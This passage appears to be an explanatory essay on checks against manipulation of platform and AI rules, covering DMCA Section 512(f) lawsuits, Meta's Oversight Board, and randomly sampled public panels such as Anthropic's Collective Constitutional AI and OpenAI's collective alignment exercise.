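The American rule against false copyright notices relies on lawsuits. Section 512(f) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that something infringes copyright, or that a service removed it by mistake, liable for the resulting damages and legal fees. Nobody publishes a regular count of these lawsuits, but successful ones are rare compared with the billions of takedown requests that Google alone has handled.

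One reason is that the law covers only people who "knowingly" make false claims. In *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.*, Stephanie Lenz sued over a takedown notice against a 29-second home video of her small child dancing to a Prince song. A federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider whether a use is lawful before they send a notice, but that an honest belief protects them even if it is unreasonable. The dispute lasted more than ten years and ended in a settlement. People who lie are easier to sue in theory, but they often hide their names or live abroad, like the men in Google's T-shirt case. In 2015 WordPress's owner, Automattic, won about $25,000 from a man who had used a false notice to remove a student journalist's post, but he never appeared in court.

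Section 512(f) therefore seems unlikely to deter a determined attacker. A tougher penalty could also discourage small artists from sending honest notices. Requiring senders to put down a deposit, which they lose if a notice proves false, would be quicker than a lawsuit but would also discourage artists with little money.

### Boards that publish their reasons

Independent boards can also review a company's decisions. Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore or remove a particular post, unless doing so would break the law, and it publishes its reasoning. Meta must respond publicly to the board's wider recommendations but can decline to follow them. Publishing the reasoning makes manipulation harder to hide, because outsiders can see which facts the board relied on.

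Abiri argues that such boards can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but can't justify its having so much power. Boards that depend on the company may also lack data and the means to make it carry out their decisions. Abiri wants reviewers to have guaranteed access to the record and jurisdiction that the company can't take away. The Appeals Centre's 7,378 default decisions show how much access to the record matters.

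A board also sees only the disputes that somebody brings to it. Its members may be impartial, but a well-organised group can still influence which problems they hear about.

### Panels chosen by sampling

A company can hear from people who would never complain by choosing whom to ask. If it invites 1,000 people at random, a group that makes up 1% of the population will receive about ten invitations, however determined its members are.

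In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults, selected to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, helped write rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

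Polis sorts voters into groups that tend to vote alike. Anthropic's researchers favoured statements that had support in every group, which Polis measures by multiplying the groups' approval rates:

score = product over all groups of (votes in favour + 1) / (all votes + 2).

Suppose two groups of 100 people vote on a statement. If 65 in each approve, the score is about 0.42. If all 100 in one group and 30 in the other approve, total support is the same but the score is about 0.30. Like the scoring in Community Notes, this method rewards agreement between the groups. Attackers would find it harder to fake such agreement here because they can't simply add accounts to the panel.

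The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as a "constitution", a list of principles that an AI model uses to judge answers during training. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each version. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, but the public's model showed less social bias on a standard test. In 2024 Anthropic made a small change to a commercial product by adding one principle from the exercise, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, to the constitution it used for its Claude 3 models.

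In August 2025, OpenAI published its first exercise of this kind, which it calls collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from several countries read prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the Spec, and the researchers turned the disagreements they found into proposed changes to it. OpenAI adopted some proposals and postponed or rejected others, such as allowing political content tailored to particular people, and explained why.

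Other exercises, unlike these two, have let participants talk to each other. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. In 2025 the lab announced a forum on AI agents with companies including Meta, Oracle and PayPal. Discussion gives people time to learn about a trade-off, but it also gives more influence to whoever writes the briefing materials.

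Sponsors control much of how these exercises run. Anthropic's team wrote the opening statements, removed some contributions and decided how to merge the rest. OpenAI chose the prompts and the answers, so people could express a view only on the choices it offered. Neither company let participants decide whether it should build a product at all. Both released their data, so outsiders can check the analysis, but the data leave out opinions the companies never asked for. A regulator or a university could set the questions instead. Abiri would go further and have public institutions adopt the rules, requiring them to accept a panel's proposals or justify departing from them. OpenAI does a little of this voluntarily by listing the proposals it rejected.

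A sample of 1,000 randomly chosen people is large enough to show that the public broadly rejects a rule, since the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about 3 percentage points. If the sample is spread evenly over twenty countries, though, each country has only 50 people and a margin of about 14 points. Such a panel also provides little information about small minorities, who may be the people a rule affects most. A company could recruit more people from these minorities and then adjust the weights when it calculates the overall result.

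How a survey recruits its participants matters more than how many it has. Survey companies often recruit from people who have signed up to answer questions for money, so a sample can match the population's age and income and still differ from it in other ways. Somebody could also join such a pool under several identities, or have AI answer for them. An attacker would find it harder to target a particular company this way than with a flood of thumbs-down clicks, because they can't choose which surveys they get. But if panels began to decide rules worth a lot of money, organisers would have to check identities much more carefully, for instance by inviting people by post from a public register.
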